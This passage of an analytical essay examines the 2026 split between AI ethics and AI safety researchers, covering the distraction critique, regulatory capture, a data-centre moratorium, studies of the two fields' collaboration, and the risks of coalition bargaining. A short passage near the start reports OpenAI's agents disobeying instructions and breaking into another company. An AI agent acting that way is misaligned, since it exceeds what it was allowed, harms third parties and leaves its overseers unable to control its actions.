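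Phillips's reply doesn't settle the claim about attention either. Branko Marcetic addressed that claim a week later in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He argued that exaggerating what AI can do had encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it was ready. On this view, hype directly causes present harms as well as drawing attention away from them.

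In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a European version of Seymour's argument and tries to answer Swoboda and colleagues' objection that industries such as tobacco usually play risks down. He agrees that tobacco companies sowed doubt and asked for more research, but argues that AI companies found a new method, moving attention from documented harms to possible future ones. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making.

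Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the companies' voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act. Her speech shows that a politician can warn of extinction and accept self-regulation at the same time, but not that the warning led to the acceptance, and the governments that fought the Act's rules on models had mostly talked about competitiveness. Kayser-Bril doubts that the companies planned the strategy in secret. He thinks it more likely that they saw the story was working and kept telling it.

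Bender, Hanna and Gebru also rely on the premise that the technology is merely faulty. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that in July a Claude model working with one researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. OpenAI's agents were unreliable, since they disobeyed their instructions, but they were also capable enough to break into another company.

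The premise is doubtful, and relying on it is risky for the critics. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, an essay from the left, argues that calling something hype is a technical claim about whether it works, while AI is a set of political projects. It argues that hardly any of the problems would go away if all the hype did. A company can use accurate software to watch its workers or cut their pay. Anyone who opposes such software because it makes mistakes will have a weaker case when it makes fewer. AI Now's demand that companies prove their products are lawful does not lose force as the software improves.

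### Enforcing the law and calling it enough

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, Goodman (2026) interviewed Gebru, who had recently won a Right Livelihood Award, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. Gebru said executives were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves so that nobody would hold them "liable through existing laws". She called this regulatory capture.

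The White House ceremony gave her some support, since weeks of warnings about catastrophe had ended in legally unenforceable promises. A report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up a body to write their own standards also gave her some support. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) called this "cartelization" in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*. They also worried about an essay in which Amodei suggested letting the biggest companies coordinate a slowdown.

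But the warnings also led to Sanders's bill, which no company would have written for itself. And Amodei, Altman and Musk were asking for more government oversight while Trump was resisting it, according to Cappelletti. The voluntary standards may therefore reflect what Trump would accept as much as what the companies wanted.

Gebru developed the argument on 5 November in a podcast interview, *The REAL danger of AI* (Duran, 2026). She recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change. By her account, he replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She now heard in such warnings a coded message that the technology will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

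She also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had talked up the danger because they were about to sell shares to the public, and were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell them. Altman had postponed OpenAI's sale and cited safety. But her theory would fit whether or not the companies sold shares, so it needs other evidence. Wimbish and Dayen looked for evidence in the companies' finances and suggested that the companies might want a slowdown because they were quickly using up investors' money, a claim that is easier to check than one about a coded message.

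Conservatives were using the same phrase. LaChance (2026), in *Mollie Hemingway*, reports that Hemingway, a conservative commentator, called the alarm an attempt at regulatory capture by people who wanted to censor opponents and "keep anybody else out for decades to come". Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, complained that the companies wanted to pay for their own regulator. David Sacks had made the charge against Anthropic a year earlier. There is no sign that any of them took the charge from Gebru, who had been making it for longer. They also had a different remedy in mind, because Hemingway feared a powerful regulator and not, as Gebru did, a weak one.

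Gebru's remedy sounds like an argument the industry's defenders had already made. Wimbish and Dayen's article includes the line "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" Adam Thierer of R Street argued in Congress in 2025 that existing law is enough, with support from Sean Heather of the Chamber of Commerce.

People who say existing law should be enforced want regulators and courts to act against companies now, and they may or may not want new laws as well. People who say existing law is enough want lawmakers to pass no new ones, which does not commit them to enforcing the old ones. Someone can consistently hold both views, so it is not possible to tell from the slogan alone which one they mean.

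Anyone who wants existing law enforced should oppose the moratorium that Thierer defended, because it would have stopped officials from enforcing many existing laws like Colorado's law on automated decisions and New Orleans's ordinance on facial recognition. DAIR opposed such preemption three times in 2025. Gebru had also asked the European Union in 2023 to impose new duties on developers, so her record does not suggest that she thinks present law is enough.

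Funding for technical expertise is another test of whether people who call existing law sufficient want it enforced. A regulator cannot enforce a law against a system it does not understand, so those who oppose paying for inspectors do not want much enforcement. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) calls on Congress to rebuild the technical staff it lost in 1995, when Newt Gingrich led the House. That would help lawmakers more than prosecutors, but the same reasoning applies, because somebody in government has to be able to check what companies say.

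A drawback of Gebru's position is that laws against fraud or discrimination usually apply only after somebody has been hurt, which Kak and Myers West had wanted to change. An ethics researcher who asks only for enforcement of such laws is asking for less than AI Now did in 2023, and a trade group can make the same request in the same words.

Liability could still bring the camps together. Gebru would call the attack on Hugging Face a product failure and a safety researcher would call it a loss of control, but both could want OpenAI to pay for the damage.

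### Data centres, a ban and a statement

Data centres looked like the most promising subject for a joint campaign. Gebru objects to the environmental damage they cause, safety researchers know that advanced AI depends on them, and many residents don't want one near their homes. In the spring Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would ban new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices.

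*AI populism's safety problem*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, doubts that this is a coalition. It calls the bill poorly thought out, because the bill never defines "safe" or "effective", and describes safety concerns as "a very junior partner". Environmental and labour groups have far more members, so their demands will probably prevail when they conflict with safety concerns. In SB 1047, safety concerns had carried more weight than environmental and labour demands.

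Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but to describe immigration raids, deepfakes and electricity bills. Meredith Whittaker had used it similarly in 2023 to describe harms to people in precarious jobs. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". It is unclear whether AI Now, DAIR or Data & Society endorsed the bill as organisations.

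Some people on the safety side were reluctant too. Masley, a blogger who is very worried about advanced AI, has spent much of his time correcting what he considers misconceptions about data centres and the environment. Readers ask why he doesn't go along with them for the sake of safety. He thinks the backlash could get more people to think seriously about AI but is unlikely by itself to make AI safer.

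He is holding back out of honesty, much as Maréchal did. She would not tell safety groups that a civil rights law will stop Skynet, and he will not tell protesters that data centres do more environmental damage than he believes. But people can support a moratorium together without endorsing each other's reasons, as the signers of the preemption letters showed.

Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises the executive branch, had less patience with such scruples. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (*The American Prospect*, 25 November 2026), he took safety advocates at their word that humanity might die and asked why they were not behaving accordingly. He argued that people who believe extinction is possible should accept policies they would otherwise dislike, just as patients accept chemotherapy even though they lose their hair, and firefighters knock down part of a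 building to save the rest.

Safety researchers had often asked ethics researchers to set their doubts aside and join them, but Hauser asked safety researchers to make the concessions. This is a fair test of their sincerity, up to a point. A patient accepts chemotherapy because it is likely to work, so a safety advocate can refuse a sacrifice that would not reduce the risk. Masley could give that answer about data centres. It would be harder to justify refusing a measure on those grounds if it slowed the leading companies but hurt a safety group's donors.

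Support for the superintelligence ban came partly from inside the industry. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Cappelletti mentions no ethics researcher among the supporters, but names only a few people in the article. It is unclear whether any of the ethics institutes took a position on the bill.

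In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Gebru and Torres made much the same complaint in 2024 about firms that present themselves as safety organisations. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, and included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. It is unclear whether Gebru, Bender, Hanna, Kak or Myers West signed. Signing would have committed them to very little, since people who want opposite laws had already signed.

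## Studies of the divide and proposals for cooperation

By 2026, ethics and safety researchers had been arguing about alliances for three years, mostly from personal experience and particular bills. Other researchers had tried to measure how far apart the two fields are and whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. They found that the fields seldom discuss each other's ideas, but that ordinary people can worry about both kinds of danger at once. The published arguments for cooperation rely on both findings. The objections to those arguments mostly concern money and bargaining power, which are harder to measure.

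### Who works with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 about AI safety or ethics, then mapped which authors had written papers together. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field.

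The gap is wide, but the method probably exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so two people who write a paper together automatically look more alike. The fields also overlap more than the headline figure suggests, since 51 per cent of these authors had work matching keywords from both fields.

Two researchers who have never worked together may still be linked by a chain of co-authors. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 45 people, lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random and left the collaborations as they were, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. A few prolific authors evidently connect researchers throughout the network, whatever their field. There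 is better evidence of a gap in the share of safety-ethics pairs within five links of each other, which was 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled.

People can also campaign together without writing papers together, as the signers of the 2023 brief on Europe's AI Act did.

The August 2026 study by Bo and colleagues suggests that researchers disagree less about the dangers than their public quarrel implies. Survey respondents judged human extinction and biased decisions to be the two riskiest of four scenarios. Technical, governance and sociotechnical researchers (who study how people and institutions use technology) rated severity similarly. In one of the 17 accompanying interviews, a researcher said the two fields use different methods but "the mental structure is the same". Still, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the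 other two groups did.

Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose annual conference brings the two fields together. Someone who thinks extinction risk is a fantasy, or that bias is trivial, is less likely to attend. The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers could work together, but weak evidence about the people who have refused to.

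### Four ways of engaging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways in which one field can deal with the other. They devised the scheme for research papers, but it also fits the public dispute:

- Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side, as Gebru and Torres did when they traced AI safety back to eugenics. It can expose how money decides which concerns people take seriously, but it easily turns into personal attack.
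- Disengagement means declining to discuss the other side's ideas. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West did this in *Confronting Tech Power* when they dismissed futurist worries in passing. This avoids a quarrel and leaves more time for work, but caricatures of the other side go uncorrected.
- Compartmentalised coexistence means working side by side without discussing differences. The 2025 letters against preemption mentioned both biased health-care decisions and biological weapons, and nobody who signed had to say which was worse. Coexistence can produce a broad coalition quickly. It also lets each side mention the other's concerns without doing anything about them.
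- Critical bridging means being open about disagreements while working together on problems that matter to both sides. The 2023 brief on the AI Act comes closest, because ethics and safety researchers endorsed the same account of how harm begins in a model and the same legal duties. It is an imperfect example, since the brief did not mention what its signers disagreed about.

To find out how common each approach is, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers. About half came from FAccT and another ethics conference, and the rest from safety researchers. The pair used a language model to score how much each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and checked 272 of the results themselves. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. The other 163 comprised 72 examples of coexistence, 59 of bridging and 32 of confrontation.

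The 95.4 per cent figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they score almost any paper that ignores the other field as disengaged. A paper on facial recognition may leave out extinction simply because it is irrelevant to the topic.

The 163 exceptions are more informative. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, while safety papers were about twice as likely to be examples of coexistence or bridging. Two years earlier, Häggström had expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. This does not mean that safety researchers are more open-minded. Their field already has money and political access, so it is easier for them to be polite about a field that wants more of both.

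Thirteen of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the fields discussed public oversight, such as audits and incident reports, but only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics did. Among confrontational ethics papers, seven out of 26 did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the ethics researchers most interested in enforcement, who would be the natural partners on joint legislation, are often the ones attacking AI safety.

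Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two communities to work on shared problems, without asking them to merge or adopt the same philosophy. They think the most promising shared problem is what tests of AI systems can establish. In each field, about three-quarters of the papers in the three rarer categories were concerned with this. Many safety researchers would share Alex Hanna's complaint about the coding test SWE-bench, although she made it while mocking a panel on existential risk.

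### Whether attention is zero-sum

The distraction critique assumes that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. Häggström points out that this is true only if the total amount of attention is fixed. News about extinction might make people more interested in the dangers of AI generally, and some of that interest could reach ethics researchers. Suppose 50 out of 100 newspaper articles about AI's dangers are about present harms. If an extinction scare raises the total to 150 and cuts the share about present harms to 40 per cent, there will be 60 such articles, ten more than before.

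Häggström cites two early attempts to find out whether extinction risk had been a distraction. Grunewald looked at attention and funding after the open letters of spring 2023. Google searches for well-known ethics researchers and their organisations mostly held steady or increased, and several of the researchers gained Twitter followers faster than before. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which had helped to launch DAIR, were still funding it and similar groups. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, privacy and lost jobs. Copyright was a possible exception, since a statistical model linked greater interest in existential risk with slightly less interest in copyright.

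Häggström thinks these figures point "quite clearly" to a gain for AI ethics, but warns that they cannot show what caused it. GPT-4 came out in the same weeks as the pause letter and made everything about AI more newsworthy. Ethics researchers might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The other attempt was an experiment, which deals with that problem better. Friedrich (2023) found that people first exposed to AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing AI ethics problems. If the distraction critique were right about individuals, they would have been less supportive.

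Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not tone. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

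The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In February they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points, though the rise in June was smaller and could have been due to chance.

One result did favour the distraction critique. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants thought throughout that AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

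Some people on the safety side thought this settled the question. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

Her caution was justified, because the experiments measured ratings, and a person can rate two problems equally highly, while foundations have limited money and legislative committees have limited time for hearings. A legislator may care about biased hiring software as much as ever and still drop it from a bill because the best-organised lobbyists asked for something else. Reading five headlines once also differs greatly from spending months with advisers who talk mainly about catastrophe.

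The distraction argument, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, is largely about institutions. They list four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future AI. A survey of the public can't measure any of these directly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

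None of this shows that institutions were distracted. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California's legislators considered dozens of other AI bills alongside SB 1047. In Britain, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords had apparently heard the extinction argument and kept their attention on nearer problems. To settle the question, researchers would have to examine grants, hearings and bill drafting, and work out what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

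### The cases for cooperation

Häggström argues for cooperation on the grounds that both sides oppose the accelerationists. He also suggests that his own side make a concession. He still accepts the longtermist argument for preventing extinction, but thinks safety researchers should use it less in public and simply point out that AI might kill everyone now alive. That would remove one of Gebru and Torres's objections, but not the most important one, which is to the goal of building AGI.

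Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* gives his case some support. It compares a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety groups, with Marc Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy. The institute wants governments to halt or strictly limit the most advanced AI, and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful technology even when it works. Both allow for a decision not to build something, which Andreessen regards as the enemy of progress. But the institute is mainly concerned with survival and DAIR with justice. The comparison also uses only one text from each camp, which cannot represent everyone in it.

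A common opponent is most useful when it threatens both sides at once, as with the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. When the two sides are deciding which law to pass, they may have different opponents. A start-up that fights a rule on hiring software might not care about a rule for frontier models, while a large lab might fight the frontier rule and not care about the hiring one.

Some safety advocates have argued since 2023 that the two camps share an interest in opposing concentrated power. If AI is little more than a clever mimic, companies harm people by putting it in charge of decisions it can't make properly, and if it is close to superintelligence, they endanger everyone by building it. Either way, they argue, a few companies are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, and should be restrained. They point out that much smaller coalitions have held back solar geoengineering,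 which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for at least a decade.

This argument is better than the appeal to a common opponent because it gives ethics researchers something they have long wanted. Safety researchers would have to accept that the problem includes who controls AI, not just how to make it obey. Bernie Sanders had reached much the same position by 2026.

But people who agree about who is to blame may still want opposite remedies. Breaking up a large AI company would reduce its power, but a safety researcher might fear that the smaller companies would race each other and take more risks. Open models divide people in a similar way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined papers on the subject and concluded that the central disagreement was about how much centralised control over AI is justified.

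Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, think that describing researchers as two camps contributes to the divide. Researchers disagree about many things, such as whether intelligence can be measured or open models are dangerous, and their answers do not split neatly into two sets. When people sort themselves into two groups anyway, they stereotype each other more easily, and the dispute can become partisan, as happened with climate change and Covid-19.

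They make five proposals:

- Governments should give different teams responsibility for different dangers, so that one concern does not have to displace another.
- People from many backgrounds should work together on particular problems. One of their examples is an open letter asking for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI.
- Researchers should test disputed claims where they can, including the claim that the fields compete for attention.
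- People should say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own.
- The public should have more say in how companies and governments develop AI, for example through citizens' assemblies.

Bristow and colleagues also report that some ethics researchers, in return for cooperating, want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction helps AI companies, whether or not the risk is real. This is a good place to start because a safety researcher could admit it without giving up any belief about AI. But it would also be a small concession, so an ethics researcher might reasonably ask for something more.

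Their claim that progress in one field is likely to be progress in the other is too optimistic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a warning that methods for reducing toxic speech can make language models biased against marginalised groups. A company that makes its chatbot safer this way may leave the people ethics researchers care about worse off.

### Money, power and bargaining

The most practical objection to an alliance concerns funding. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers complain that safety groups recruit more students, place more people in influential jobs and attract money that could have gone to work on present harms. Some safety researchers deny that there is an imbalance.

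The impressions of two participants in the 2026 interviews support the complaint to some extent. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that even at IASEAI, an organisation designed to treat both fields equally, "the safety groups have money and presence". The other participant said that IASEAI's attempts to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year".

Joint research could make the imbalance worse, because some ways of studying harm cost far more than others. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 experiment with human participants. Another thought a purely computational paper could cost less than $1,000. Ethics researchers often need to observe or interview the people whom AI affects, whereas safety researchers can do much of their work on the models. A shared programme that favours quick, cheap papers will tend to shift towards safety research even if nobody intends it.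 Bo and colleagues recommend that funders allow for the difference in cost, and an interviewee who reviews grants had seen some progress on this.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study, though they acknowledge it may be the main cause of confrontation between the fields. If so, a list of shared research problems won't be enough to end the confrontation. Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind, and a critic of industry influence would probably want to know that before agreeing to cooperate.

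Unequal power also affects what happens to a concern once both sides have adopted it. Of the papers that engaged seriously with the other field, or at least combined ideas from both, 42 to 50 per cent discussed discrimination as a risk, compared with 35 per cent of disengaged papers. But only 18 to 25 per cent worked on methods for making AI fairer, compared with 30 per cent of disengaged papers. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but they match the pattern ethics researchers fear, in which people cite ethics concerns to show breadth and then work on something else.

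Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This gives safety campaigners a practical reason to talk more about present harms, whether or not they care about them. Ethics researchers may gain useful allies this way, but they will find it harder to tell which ones will still defend measures against those harms when a bill's sponsors decide what to cut.

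Bargaining is dangerous even when everyone involved is sincere. Suppose a legislator offers a coalition a stronger rule on frontier models if it gives up a rule on hiring software. Somebody who believes that AI may kill everyone should probably accept. Bristow and colleagues describe safety researchers' values as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, and those of ethics researchers as giving priority to the worst off. The trade looks sensible on the utilitarian view, but to someone who puts the worst off first, it looks like a betrayal of the people the coalition had promised to help.

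An ethics researcher who considers extinction a fantasy would have the same reason to give up the rule on frontier models. But the partner with more money and lobbyists is more likely to be present when the offer comes. The partners could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance that neither will support a bill without the other's main demand, or by publishing a detailed text before they look for supporters, as AI Now and DAIR did with the brief on Europe's AI Act. They could also campaign for separate bills, but then each would have less reason to help the other.

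Even a fair compromise between ethics and safety researchers could leave other people out. For example, a US bill that covered both groups' priorities might still do nothing for OpenAI's contractors in Kenya. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither fear of extinction nor the usual focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do in the global South. It mentions Kenya, which had misinformation wars before chatbots arrived, and accuses those who put existential risk first of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Ethics researchers have made the same complaint about safety researchers for years.
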